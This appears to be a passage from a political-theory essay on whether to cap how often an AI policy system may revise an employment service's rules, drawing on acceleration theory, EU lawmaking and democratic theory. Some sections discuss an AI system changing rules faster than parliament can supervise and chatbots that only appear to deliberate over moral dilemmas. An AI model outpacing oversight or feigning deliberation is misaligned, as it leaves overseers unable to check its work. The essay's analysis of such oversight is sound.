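The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa warns that social, economic and technological change has become too rapid for existing democratic institutions to steer, a warning quoted in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (Saward 2015). In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book *Social Acceleration* (2013), Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time, such as goods produced per day or jobs held per lifetime. A fast process that depends on a slow one has to keep waiting for it, and the two may fall so far out of step that everything stops. Rosa calls this *desynchronization*. The political theorist Sheldon Wolin made a similar diagnosis, and both Rosa and Wolin stress that democracy needs time for people with different interests to deliberate.

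This argument can support a cap or count against one. If unemployment changes faster than parliament can revise the subsidy, a system that adjusts the threshold every month helps policy keep up with the economy, and a cap would make it lag further behind. But if the system changes rules faster than parliament can supervise it, the system is itself one of the fast processes that democracy can't steer, and a cap would help parliament keep up. The employment service could easily face both problems at once, with rules that change too slowly to match the labour market but too fast for parliament to supervise.

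Van Kersbergen's *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy* describes the same dilemma for governments in general. They can act faster by bypassing democratic procedures, or keep the procedures and solve problems too late. William Scheuerman, another theorist of acceleration, connects bypassing them with a shift of power to the executive. Van Kersbergen expects either choice to make people more disillusioned with democracy. He also considers acceleration theory short on causal and empirical precision, so it would be unwise to derive a review interval from it.

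Rosa does suggest a way to combine the two speeds. He argues that economies could speed up partly because law and other institutions stayed stable, which let people plan and invest for the long term. Removing every brake on change might therefore slow economies down. For the employment service, this would mean fixing the system's goal, the right to appeal and the permitted range of thresholds for years, while the threshold moved freely within that range, much as Minnesota's road tolls do. Rosa's argument favours a fixed outer range over a limit on the number of changes. It also favours making these fixed rules slow to change, so that parliament can't revise the range every time the threshold reaches its edge.

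### The case against slowness

Michael Saward, a British political theorist, finds "slow democracy" an evocative idea that its supporters have hardly developed. He disputes that fast processes are generally harder to govern than slow ones. Governments can often regulate fast investment decisions, while global warming and ageing populations develop slowly and have proved very difficult to deal with. Politicians also shape how fast politics appears to move, so a government's visible pace is a poor guide to how carefully it deliberates. A mayor may promise immediate action in public while she consults widely and weighs her options in private.

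He regards pace as a matter of *democratic design* and lists devices that could slow decisions down where that is useful, including committee scrutiny, formal pauses for public comment, pilot projects, citizens' juries and referendums in several stages. He also proposes giving more power to local governments and self-governing associations. A rate cap would fit easily into the list as a device suitable for some decisions and not for others. The list is only a starting point and gives no lengths for the pauses.

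A defender of slowness could accept most of this and still argue that staging can't speed up some activities. A mayor can make a decision look faster than it is, but twenty people on a citizens' jury still need several days to hear the evidence and question the witnesses. Saward agrees that deliberation takes time. The two sides still disagree about whether democracy as a whole has a natural pace, but a rate cap doesn't depend on the answer. Setting one requires only an estimate of how long people take to examine a particular kind of rule.

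The sociologist Filip Vostal is more hostile to slowness. In *Slowing down modernity* (2017), he argues that it has become a lifestyle product for the urban middle class, that many people experience it as unwanted, and that as a political goal it can combine parochialism with fear. He quotes Margaret Archer's remark that a slower pace of life is a luxury for the better-off. But he concludes that neither fast nor slow is a universal solution.

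His criticism applies to the employment service. A person with a secure job can easily be patient about the rules for unemployed people, while the delay harms a jobseeker on the wrong course. People could also ask for more time to hide their fear of a change. If the system proposed opening a popular course to refugees, hostile reviewers could keep asking for further study without ever saying that they opposed it. A cap would help them hide their opposition unless it set a deadline for the review and made them give reasons.

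Rosa had already answered a similar charge from the German politician Peter Glotz, who called deceleration an aggressive ideology of the victims of modernization. Rosa agrees that some movements for slowness are nostalgic and anti-modern, but replies that Glotz overlooks the pauses and stable institutions that modern societies need to function. He also points out that people rarely want everything to slow down. They want the supermarket cashier and the tax official to hurry up so that they have more time for themselves and their families. A rate cap suits these mixed wishes better than a general slowdown because it doesn't delay individual claims.

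The political theorists William Connolly and Simon Glezos see opportunities in speed. In *Neuropolitics* (2002), Connolly argues that a faster pace of life, despite its dangers, can make people less certain that their own way of living is the natural one, which makes room for greater pluralism. Saward quotes Glezos, who wrote *The Politics of Speed* (2012), as saying that faster technology creates new problems for democratic government but also new tools, some of which could let more people take part. For example, suppose the employment system detects within weeks that its rules fail people who deliver food for an app between spells of unemployment. They could get a better rule without first building a movement, which a small and scattered group might never manage. A yearly cap would make them wait up to a year for that rule.

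Defenders of slowness can reply that getting a better rule from a machine isn't the same as taking part in politics. The delivery workers may also need time to dispute how the system has classified them, and other groups may want to object that their support will shrink. But these arguments don't require proposals to come slowly. The service could let anyone suggest a change at any time, publish the system's assessment of it the next day, and still cap the changes it puts into force.

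### Do people value slowness, or only the look of it?

People seem to like machines that take their time over moral questions. In *Reverence over Rapidness*, Yang reports twelve preregistered experiments with 6,971 participants, who thought more highly of an AI decision-maker if it took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral ones with the same structure. The moral cases included classic dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and ordinary problems of dividing resources. The effect disappeared when the slower decision wasn't moral or involved no trade-off.

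Consequences made little difference, and participants still preferred the slower AI when its slowness led to worse outcomes. Yang attributes this preference mainly to people overextending an intuition about good moral decision-makers, and much less to any belief that the slower AI had a better mind or had made a better decision. The intuition is sensible enough when applied to humans, since a judge who sentences someone to prison in five seconds has almost certainly not thought about the case.

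A smaller study found something similar without using moral dilemmas. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov asked 240 people to do common office tasks with a chatbot and varied how quickly it answered (NYU Tandon, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*). Participants rated slower answers as more useful and more intelligent, even though the output was identical (Washington Square News, 2026). *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) summarises other experiments in which people considered slow, deliberate thinkers more intelligent and reliable than intuitive ones, even when both got the right answer.

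None of this is good evidence for a rate cap. If people approve of a delay regardless of its results, their approval can't show that the delay improved anything. The experiments also concern what Susser calls duration, which a cap doesn't restrict. A system could spend a week on each revision and still revise the rule 52 times a year.

The findings do show how easily a government could fake deliberation. The employment service could finish a new rule in seconds, hold it for a month under the label "ethical review", and gain public trust even though nobody had looked at it. A chatbot's words can also give a false impression of deliberation. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes chatbots that say how hard a moral dilemma is and then make nearly uniform choices, so their apparent ambivalence seems superficial.

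Counting how often reviewers reject a proposal is one way to tell a real review from a staged one. If a fifth of the system's proposals are bad and reviewers catch half of those, as in the earlier example, they should reject about five out of 52 in a year. The chance that they would reject none is about 0.4%. A year without rejections would mean that the system had become much better than expected or, more worryingly, that the reviewers were letting the time pass without examining the proposals.

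## Does speed itself shift political power?

Reviewers may also fail to reject any changes because policy moves too fast for them to do so. Some political theorists argue more broadly that a faster pace gives more influence to whoever can act or respond fastest, even if nobody's legal powers change. Influence here means a party's ability to bring the final policy closer to what it wants. If the theorists are right, an employment ministry that starts revising its rules every week will gain influence relative to parliament, the courts and the jobseekers' association, even though their legal powers stay the same.

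### Fast executives and slow legislatures

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that the United States should have a single president, rather than two presidents or one who needed a council's consent. He thought "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one person than to a group. But he thought quick decisions in a legislature were more often harmful than useful. Disagreement there can block good plans, but it also makes members deliberate and restrains the majority. He saw no such benefit from disagreement among the people who carry out a law.

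Hamilton wanted a fast branch to carry out the laws and a slower one to make them, but he was not warning that speed would shift power. A policy optimizer doesn't fit this division between branches, because a ministry uses it to make rules at an executive's pace. Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer because the public would know whom to blame, whereas a president with a council could always say that the council had overruled him. An employment minister could blame her AI system in the same way.

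The German jurist Carl Schmitt described what happens when executives make the rules themselves. His work with the Nazi regime compromises him as a source. He lost his powerful position in legal academia only in 1936, after infighting with rivals. Scholars still debate whether he acted from ambition or conviction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* finds a strong case that his anti-liberal legal theory and antisemitism disposed him to support the regime.

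Carl Schmitt argued in a wartime lecture, published in 1950 and translated in *Carl Schmitt's European Jurisprudence* (von Bogdandy, Mehring and Hussain, 2022), that war, revolution and inflation had made every European country legislate faster since 1914. Parliaments let governments issue decrees, which people called "motorised law". Agencies then began to issue directives, or "motorised decrees", which they could send only to those concerned, without publishing them, and could change overnight.

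In Schmitt's account, independent lawyers lose power when law changes quickly. A nineteenth-century scholar could find a meaning in a statute that its drafters had not intended, and the statute usually lasted long enough for others to adopt his reading. Nobody outside the agency can do that with a directive that may change tomorrow. The same could happen at the employment service. If the rule changed every week, a lawyer's guide to it would be out of date within days, and jobseekers would have to ask the service what the rule meant.

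Schmitt treated parliamentary states and dictatorships as examples of the same trend, but the Nazis, unlike the parliamentary states, also abolished the legal limits on their power. His account therefore can't show how much of the change came from speed.

In 1977, the French theorist Paul Virilio proposed a science of speed, which he called "dromology". His starkest example is nuclear war. As missiles become faster, leaders have less time to decide whether an alarm is real, until only an automatic system can respond in time. Power then moves away from presidents as well as parliaments. This is an extreme case because nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas a ministry can reverse most changes to a subsidy. In *High-Speed Society*, Rosa and Scheuerman (2008) call Virilio's attempt innovative but find that acceleration generally remains poorly defined.

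Scheuerman had already made a more careful argument in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002). He hypothesizes that executives gain power because they seem best equipped to act quickly, and social and economic change keeps creating problems that seem to need quick action. They can gain still more by exaggerating or inventing crises. He says only systematic empirical research could confirm this hypothesis.

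He also questions whether executives are fast. A modern executive consists of many competing agencies, and even dictatorships can be slow and inefficient. Modern communication also lets many people exchange views much faster than in Hamilton's day. A policy optimizer would make the executive faster again, at least at drafting, because a ministry could get a draft rule in minutes without waiting for its own departments.

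Courts can gain power from speed too. Amending the US Constitution is so slow that judges have done much of the updating by reinterpreting the text. During the New Deal, when some reformers wanted an amendment to give the new welfare state a firm legal basis, President Roosevelt objected that the country could "no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags." Courts are slow, but they are faster than the amendment procedure, and this relative speed seems to be what matters.

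### How pace could change the outcome

Speed could turn into influence in at least four ways, and none of them requires a change in anyone's legal powers.

One way speed can shift power is through control of the agenda. Suppose a hiring subsidy starts after 26 weeks of unemployment, an AI system proposes 15 weeks, and the reviewers think 20 would be best. With enough time, the reviewers could write their own 20-week rule. If they have time only to say yes or no, they will accept 15, because it is five weeks away from what they want and the present rule is six weeks away. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this advantage in 1978. Anyone who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has it, and a fast pace can turn an ordinary proposal into such an offer by leaving no time for a counter-proposal.

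A fast mover can also make a policy harder to reverse before anyone reviews it. If the new threshold takes effect at once, employers will soon promise jobs that depend on it, and going back to 26 weeks will break those promises. The reviewers might then keep even a 13-week rule, which they would have rejected beforehand because it is seven weeks from what they want.

Frequent changes also exhaust opponents, who must review each proposal while the system can produce another with almost no work. The jobseekers' association, for example, could examine only a third of the revisions from a system that issued them weekly. The US Transportation Department's 30-day drafting plan would shift the burden to opponents in the same way.

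Finally, a rule that keeps changing is hard to challenge in court. Suppose the association sues over the 15-week threshold and the case takes eight months. By then, a system that updates the rule weekly could have replaced it about 35 times, and the judge may have nothing left to strike down. American federal courts often dismiss such cases as moot, but may let them continue if the agency could easily bring the old rule back. The association would do better to sue over the system's goal or the procedure for changing the rule, which are less likely to change during the case.

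### Who gained when EU lawmaking took a shortcut?

A good test of the claim would compare the same institutions, with the same legal powers, making decisions at different speeds. EU lawmaking comes fairly close. Since 1999, the Parliament and the Council have been able to pass a law at first reading instead of going through up to three rounds. They did so for 28% of laws in the 1999–2004 term, 72% in 2004–2009 and 85% in 2009–2014.

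To finish so early, the two sides usually reach a deal in *trilogues*, closed meetings between small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* describes these meetings as now the standard way of reaching agreement. It says the teams have become more accountable to their own institutions, but the meetings could still be more transparent.

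Critics feared that early deals would benefit the negotiators at everyone else's expense, including the rapporteur, who is the member of Parliament in charge of the bill, and the government holding the Council's rotating presidency. *The consequences of concluding codecision early* tested this on a set of politically prominent laws. It compared how successfully different parties bargained when the deal came at an early or a late reading, allowing for differences between the laws and for conflict between the institutions. Its hypothesis was that early deals would favour these negotiators, but it found that laws passed early were no closer to the position of the rapporteur's party group or of the presidency.

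The shortcut may instead have shifted influence between the institutions. *Reconsidering the European Parliament's legislative influence* argues that the Council has too few staff and too little time for its growing workload, so the Parliament can win more concessions in early informal talks than in conciliation, the final stage. If so, the elected Parliament gains at the expense of the Council's national ministers. Scheuerman's argument would predict the opposite, although this result fits the broader claim that influence goes to whoever can keep up. The Commission does not seem to have lost influence. An analysis of data up to 2016 on how heavily the other institutions amended the Commission's proposals found that trilogues had not made it harder for the Commission to preserve them.

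These results count against the idea that a faster procedure automatically favours insiders, but they aren't decisive. A first-reading deal skips stages but isn't necessarily quick. The first reading has no deadline, unlike the later ones, and deals there took about a year and a half on average. Trilogues are also more private than a public debate, so any shift in influence could come from secrecy rather than speed. Rasmussen (2007) points out that the chances different interests within the Parliament and the Council have of affecting a law vary considerably between the first reading and the later ones, so someone other than the rapporteur or the presidency may have gained or lost influence.

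The choice of laws also matters, because outsiders watch prominent laws closely, which makes it harder for a small group of negotiators to get its way. Most of an employment system's weekly revisions would be obscure, so its operators might have more freedom than a rapporteur handling a prominent bill.

### Decrees and emergencies

Decrees speed up rule-making much more than trilogues do. But they are a poor test of what speed alone does, because a president who can issue decrees has an additional legal power as well as a faster procedure.

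Weimar Germany shows how hard it is to separate speed from a shift in power. Schmitt recounts that on 7 December 1923 the government imposed emergency taxes under Article 48 of the constitution, which gave the president emergency powers, because parliament had not yet passed an act authorising such decrees. Parliament passed the act the next day. From July 1930, financial and economic rules were usually made by presidential decree. In 1932 parliament passed only five laws, while the president issued about 60 emergency decrees.

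The turning point in 1930 was mainly about votes rather than speed. Parliament rejected the government's financial plans, and the president enacted them by decree. Within days, parliament used its legal right to cancel the decree. The president then dissolved parliament and issued a new decree. Parliament had acted quickly enough, but the president won because he had the power to dissolve it.

Brazil is a better example of how a policy can become hard to reverse before legislators review it. Its 1988 constitution lets the president issue *provisional measures*, which take effect as law at once. Originally they lapsed after 30 days unless Congress approved them, but presidents kept reissuing them. The measure that put a new currency, the real, into circulation in July 1994 became ordinary law only in June 1995. By then people were already using the real, and Congress could hardly have abolished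 it.

A constitutional amendment in 2001 made it harder for presidents to keep these measures in force without a vote. It limited them to 60 days, with one extension, and stopped presidents from reissuing a lapsed measure in the same annual session. But if Congress had not dealt with a measure within 45 days, the measure now blocked most other votes, which gave presidents more control over what Congress voted on. A deadline for human reviewers could likewise give whoever submits proposals more control over what the reviewers consider, if there were so many proposals that reviewers had no time for questions of their own.

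Scheuerman thinks the 2008 financial crisis confirmed his argument. In the interview *Les nouveaux rythmes de la politique dans les sociétés à grande vitesse* (Multitudes, 2011), he says that President George W. Bush's first bank rescue plan would have given the Treasury almost dictatorial authority, and that Bush accepted some legal limits only after Congress resisted. The crisis let the executive make the first offer, which is consistent with the agenda-setting argument. But Congress rewrote the plan and passed it in about two weeks, which is fast for a legislature. Congress could not have done this for a new plan every week, since here it had only one plan to deal with and the public was watching closely.

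### When the faster side has to follow

So far, this section has considered how speed affects a rule-maker's dealings with the institutions that can check it. Speed can have the opposite effect with the people the rule-maker governs, who also respond to its rules.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, and a population that changes its behaviour to get better scores. Both sides learn about each other over time. In game theory, the *leader* is the side that moves first, expecting the other to respond, and the *follower* is the side that responds.

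If the bank keeps a formula for a year, applicants have plenty of time to find the best way to satisfy it. The bank has to choose the formula with their response in mind, so the bank leads. If the bank instead updates the formula every few hours while applicants change their behaviour only once a week, the current formula hardly matters to them, because it will soon change in response to what they do. Their best choice is the behaviour that draws the most favourable new formula, so the applicants lead. Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two sides reach these outcomes through learning under certain conditions, including that one side updates much more often than the other and that the applicants learn well from experience.

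When one side's gain is always the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has to show her hand first will lose. Leading is valuable when the other side's reaction is useful to the leader, as it was for some ride-hailing drivers in a case that Zrnic and colleagues cite. The drivers agreed to log off together, the pricing algorithm registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers came back for the higher fares. The algorithm's speed made this possible. If fares had changed once a month, the drivers might have had to give up a month's income first.

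Both sides can prefer that the governed lead. An example from the paper, adapted here to the employment service, shows why. Suppose the service uses a questionnaire to predict how much each jobseeker would gain from a training course, and everyone wants a high predicted gain. If everyone answered honestly, the service would give the questionnaire a weight of 1, adding one point to the prediction for each extra point on the questionnaire. People can overstate their answers by up to two points. If everyone overstates by *m* points, the most accurate weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), and each person's predicted gain rises by *m*/(1 + *m*²).

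| | Overstatement | Weight | Service's avoidable error | Rise in predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rule | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fast rule, jobseekers act together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fast rule, jobseekers act alone | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the rule is slow, all jobseekers overstate as much as possible, because the weight on their answers won't change in the meantime. The service expects this and largely ignores the questionnaire. When the rule is fast, overstating by two points soon lowers the weight, so jobseekers as a group do best by overstating by only one. The service then predicts more accurately, and jobseekers get better scores, than under the slow rule. If people could overstate by at most one point, both rules would give the same result.

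Zrnic and colleagues treat the population as a single player. The last row extends their example to jobseekers who act separately. No jobseeker can change the weight by holding back alone, so each overstates by the full two points and the benefit of the fast rule disappears. In this example, fast updating helps only people who can coordinate. The example is also artificial because it doesn't let the service subtract the average overstatement from everyone's answers, which a real service would probably try first.

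They got a similar result for *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating the probability that someone belongs in one of two groups, such as people who will repay a loan and people who won't. Only people in the unfavourable group, like those who won't repay, could alter their data. They proved that neither side ever does worse when the governed lead. In simulations, both sides did better when people could alter their data a lot and 10% or 50% of the population belonged in the favourable group. The advantage vanished when that share was 90%, or when people could alter their data only half as much.

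### Organised groups and slow rulers

Zrnic and colleagues had online platforms in mind, so applying this model to public policy is an inference. But it suggests that fast updating can give influence to organised groups that learn to anticipate the system.

Suppose the largest employers agree to postpone hiring for two weeks. The employment system records fewer people finding work and lowers the subsidy threshold. The employers then hire as usual and receive a subsidy for workers who would not have qualified before. If each week of delay costs an employer £200 per job and the extra subsidy is worth £1,000, the employer gains £600 per job. If the service revised the threshold only once a quarter, the employers might have to wait up to 13 weeks, which would cost £2,600 per job, more than the subsidy is worth.

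A quarterly cap would not stop employers from manipulating the figures if they knew the revision date and the system used only the latest data. They could postpone hiring for just the two weeks before that date. The system would have to use results from the whole quarter to make this expensive.

Unorganised jobseekers could hardly try anything similar. A jobseeker who turns down work to make the figures look worse loses a wage and gains nothing. Taxpayers play no part in this, although they pay for the subsidy, just as passengers paid the drivers' higher fares.

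A slow rule, by contrast, can strengthen the ministry. If the ministry can't change the threshold until the next quarter, it has no reason to give in to a two-week hiring freeze, and employers know this. That is welcome when employers are trying to extract a subsidy, but less so when jobseekers are trying to get the ministry to respond to a harsh rule it set to save money. A rate cap could therefore weaken the ministry's position against parliament while strengthening it against the people the rule affects.

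This is compatible with Scheuerman's fear. A weekly system could be too fast for parliament to supervise and still be easy for large employers to steer. Parliament would then lose influence, but the ministry would not gain much of it.

The model also leaves out control of the goal. The decision-maker's goal is always accurate prediction, and nobody can change it. The drivers could move the fares, but they could not make the company give more weight to their income. In politics, much of the struggle is over what a policy should achieve. A ministry that decides whether its system should raise life satisfaction or cut spending keeps a great deal of power, even if the employers can predict every change in the threshold.

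The model also doesn't show who should choose the pace. Zrnic and colleagues let the decision-maker choose how often to update and keep the population's pace fixed, though they acknowledge that people may choose their pace too. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to move more slowly than the other, and they might never interact. A cap set by parliament would take the choice of pace away from the ministry, but the employers could still decide how long to hold back their hiring.

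## Is self-government worth the welfare that waiting costs?

A quarterly cap would delay the employment service's better rule for assigning advisers by about six and a half weeks on average. The rule would raise life satisfaction by 0.05 points for each of 2 million jobseekers, so the delay would deprive them of 12,500 point-years in total, worth about £81 per jobseeker at the Treasury's valuation. If the reviewers then find nothing wrong with the rule, the wait has prevented no harm, and the public has gained only the chance to examine the rule, and reject it, before it applied to anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether such a chance has value in itself, and so about how much welfare a society should give up for it.

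### If procedures are only tools

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2019) holds in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* that a society should have whichever political system would bring about the best results, judged impartially. Philosophers call this view *instrumentalism*. Many instrumentalists support democracy because they expect it to produce better results than the alternatives, but they don't consider letting everyone have a say valuable in itself.

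For instrumentalists, the six-and-a-half-week wait was a pure loss. They think a cap is justified only if it stops enough bad rules to make up for the good ones it delays. If a cap leads to more deaths than it prevents, they will want to loosen it.

Arneson illustrates the view with five people roped together and stranded on a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and two are novices who demand an equal vote on the route. He sides with the experienced climbers. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if that makes the decision worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. This holds, in his view, even if the worst outcome is a broken bone or another night in the cold, and even if the descent takes the rest of their lives. He allows that there may be some small reason to avoid imposing a hierarchy on people, but thinks the high stakes in politics would outweigh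 it.

If the employment system were as reliable as the climbers, jobseekers would have an equally weak claim to delay it. But everyone on the mountain wants to get down alive, so the novices can judge the climbers' record by that goal. Jobseekers and taxpayers disagree about what the employment service is for, so they may also disagree about whether the system's record is good. The climbers will also fall if they choose badly, whereas a bad choice by the system won't harm it and may do little harm to the minister in charge.

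An instrumentalist could still support a cap for reasons that aren't captured by the figures for a single rule. *Power, not Wisdom* makes an instrumental case for democracy that rests on who holds power and doesn't need voters to be wise. If a cap makes it harder for a ministry to favour its allies, the harm this prevents counts in the cap's favour. Arneson points out that the results an instrumentalist counts need not be measures of welfare. Someone who cares about people relating as equals can count that as a result, and might accept a cap that slightly lowers life satisfaction if it makes those relations more equal.

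The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a voting procedure as a problem of minimising both the harm that other people's decisions do to you and the time and effort of reaching a decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains. If every change needs unanimous consent, nobody can impose anything on you, but the bargaining could go on indefinitely. A self-interested person who didn't know her own future would therefore balance the two, probably by choosing something close to majority rule. She could choose a review period in the same way, accepting some delay, but not unlimited delay, to guard against bad rules.

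### If an equal say matters in itself

Thomas Christiano thinks an equal say in political decisions has value beyond the results it produces. People disagree about how to organise the society they share, and everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests. Each person also has an interest in being able to see that others treat her as an equal. On his account, while the disagreement lasts, giving everyone an equal say is the only way to show publicly that they are treated as equals.

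It follows, as Ten explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, that citizens have a duty to obey a democratic decision even when it is wrong. So if parliament adopts a quarterly cap, the ministry can't ignore it just because its own figures show that jobseekers would gain from an earlier change. But the duty exists only because parliament chose the cap, and a vote to let the system change the rule every week would have had the same authority. Christiano's argument is about who should decide how fast policy changes, and it doesn't favour a slow pace over a fast one.

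Christiano's theory also limits what a democracy may do. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he derives liberal rights and an economic minimum from the same principle that supports an equal say. A parliament that violates the principle undermines its own claim to obedience. Suppose a faulty rule leaves some jobseekers without money for food, and the cap keeps it in force for three months. On this view, their claim to an economic minimum could undercut the cap's authority, however few they are, but a loss of 0.05 points would not, even if 2 million people suffered it.

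Niko Kolodny bases democracy on social equality. Political decisions use force, and he argues that people with more power over its use have a higher social status than everyone else. Arneson notes that Kolodny's ideal requires citizens to have equal influence, which they would also have if none of them had any. If a random process that nobody controlled settled every question, no citizen would rank above another. An AI system that nobody controlled would likewise be compatible with social equality, however fast it changed the rules. In practice, a ministry chooses the system's goal and can switch it off, so the inequality is between the people who run the system and everyone else. A cap on the speed of policy changes reduces that inequality only if the people who review the changes represent the public better than the ministry does.

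Arneson objects that equal votes don't guarantee social equality. He imagines a place much like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. Catholics keep the vote, but the society is still rigidly hierarchical. If a fast optimizer corrected such laws and a slow majority kept restoring them, the optimizer might do better by Kolodny's own standard of social equality.

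Waldron (2006) argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* against letting judges strike down laws. He assumes a society with working legislatures and courts, whose members are committed to rights but disagree about what those rights are. He thinks arguments about whether courts or legislatures get better results are inconclusive in such a society, while arguments about fair procedure clearly favour the legislature. By the same reasoning, a forecast of higher life satisfaction would not entitle a ministry to bypass parliament while people reasonably disagreed about what the forecast was worth. The reasoning would also count against a court that enforced a cap on the speed of policy change after parliament had voted to lift it. It is weaker when nobody disputes the result, as when everyone agrees that a delay will cause three deaths.

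*In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that Waldron's side must also show that the gain in fair procedure is worth any loss in results. That requires comparing the two, and neither Christiano nor Waldron gives a rate for doing so, such as the number of point-years that a month of public debate is worth.

Valentini takes a position between the two camps. She argues that democracy has at most instrumental value where reasonable disagreement about justice is thin, but that justice itself requires democracy where the disagreement is deep. This suggests treating the service's decisions differently depending on how deep the disagreement is. Disagreement over whether the subsidy should start after 20 or 22 weeks is probably thin, if people agree on its purpose. Disagreement over whether the service should raise average life satisfaction or help the worst-off first is deep, and a forecast can't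 settle it.

### Three ways to weigh a delay

Suppose the employment service stops payments to people who miss a meeting, and this causes about two deaths a month, some of them among people who missed the meeting because they were ill. The AI system proposes a second improvement, an exemption that would prevent these deaths. Under the quarterly cap, the exemption would wait a month and a half on average, and three people would die in that time. If each would have lived another 40 years at 7 out of 10, and death counts as 0, the loss is 840 point-years, only a fifteenth of the loss from delaying the adviser rule.

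The table shows three ways of weighing self-government against welfare for both changes. The first gives self-government strict priority. The second values self-government at a set amount of welfare, here 10,000 point-years for each review. The third sets a threshold of harm above which speed takes priority, here any avoidable death.

| | Better adviser rule (12,500 point-years, no deaths) | Exemption for missed meetings (840 point-years, three deaths) |
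|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Waits | Waits |
| Price | Takes effect at once | Waits |
| Threshold | Waits | Takes effect at once |

Strict priority for self-government is hard to accept in the second case, because three people die so that others can discuss an exemption that hardly anyone would oppose. It also implies that a review should never end, because another week nearly always lets a few more people take part, and any gain in self-government outweighs any gain in welfare. A defender can reply that self-governing peoples often give their governments emergency powers, so respecting a public's decisions includes respecting the exceptions it makes. That saves the three people if the public has made such an exception. It also means giving priority to whatever the public has decided about speed, and the public may have decided to allow very fast change.

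Putting a fixed welfare value on having a say gives precise answers. Delaying the adviser rule loses about 1,900 point-years a week, so a value of 10,000 would justify a five-week review. But someone has to set that value, and most of the people who get a say lose nothing by waiting. In a country of 50 million adults, 10,000 point-years comes to £2.60 per person, which sounds cheap, but the whole loss falls on jobseekers, who are 4% of adults. A fixed value also applies only to the total loss, so small gains for many people can go ahead while an exemption that would save three lives waits.

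The amount of welfare worth giving up for a say may not be the same for every decision. Arneson's claim that high stakes outweigh a say assumes that the value of a say stays small while the stakes grow. One could argue, in the spirit of Kolodny, that a say matters more when more depends on the decision. If its value rose in exact proportion to the weekly benefit of a change, every rule would deserve the same number of weeks' wait, regardless of how much each person gained or whether it affected two thousand jobseekers or two million. Much of the two philosophers' disagreement about a cap would be about how fast the value of a say grows with the stakes.

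The threshold comes closest to existing practice. American agencies, for example, can skip the usual waiting period in an emergency. It also fits the view of Kapelner, who thinks there are strong reasons for democracy apart from its results but accepts that emergencies can outweigh them. But small losses never reach the threshold, however many there are. If the system found twenty improvements a year like the adviser rule, the cap would cause a loss of 250,000 point-years, as much as keeping about 540,000 people out of work for a year, and none of the twenty would qualify for an exception.

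Combining the last two avoids the worst results of each. A change that prevents deaths or other severe harm to individuals would go ahead at once, and a price would limit how long everything else could wait. The exemption would take effect immediately and the adviser rule after at most five weeks. Someone would still have to check any claim that lives are at stake, since a ministry in a hurry would have a strong reason to make one.

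### Keeping the old rule is also a choice

All three methods treat the old rule as a neutral default and require any change to be justified. Critics of slow procedure reject this because, while reviewers consider the adviser rule, the service continues to assign particular people to worse support every day under the old one, even though it could stop.

Even people who value an equal say have reason to worry about a cap, because it favours the status quo. If 60% of the public would support the adviser rule on the day the system proposes it, the other 40% get their way until the quarter ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rules requiring unanimity or a large majority also favour the status quo, whereas simple majority rule is neutral between the options. A defender of the cap can answer that nobody knows what the public thinks until it has had time to think, but this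 justifies only as much delay as the thinking takes.

The political scientist Jacob Hacker, writing about American social policy in 2004, used the term *policy drift* to describe how a rule's effects change when the rule stays the same but the world around it changes. The US federal minimum wage is an example. It rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 in July 2025, when consumer prices were about 50% higher, so it bought a third less. To keep up with prices, it would have had to rise to about $10.88, or roughly $7,500 more a year for a full-time worker. Most states have set higher minimums, so the loss fell mainly on low-paid workers in the others.

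Congress never voted to cut the minimum wage by a third. Some members opposed an increase because they expected it to destroy jobs, and economists still disagree about how many would be lost, so the workers' loss doesn't measure the total loss of welfare. The wage's decline also resulted from political deadlock rather than a waiting period. At the same rate of inflation, the wage would have lost only about 0.6% of its value between quarterly reviews. Drift is a serious objection to caps that last for years or to reviews that keep ending without a decision, but a much weaker one to a wait of a few months.

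Delay also benefits opponents of new rules. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that the procedures American agencies must follow are not neutral, although lawyers tend to defend them as neutral. Each one takes up the time of a few overworked managers, so even a minor requirement can cause a bottleneck. The delay gives opponents time to lobby Congress and the White House, and perhaps to wait for the election of a friendlier president. If the agency finishes the rule, they can sue, and about one in three challenges to agency action succeeds. An agency that does nothing runs few of these risks. It can even weaken an existing rule by enforcing it less, without following any procedure.

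The employment service would face the same kind of opposition. If a company earns £2 million a week from training courses that don't work, each quarter's delay in cancelling them brings it £26 million in revenue. It can afford to commission studies that conclude the evidence is incomplete. The jobseekers on those courses may lose more than the company gains, but they are only there for a few months and have little reason to organise.

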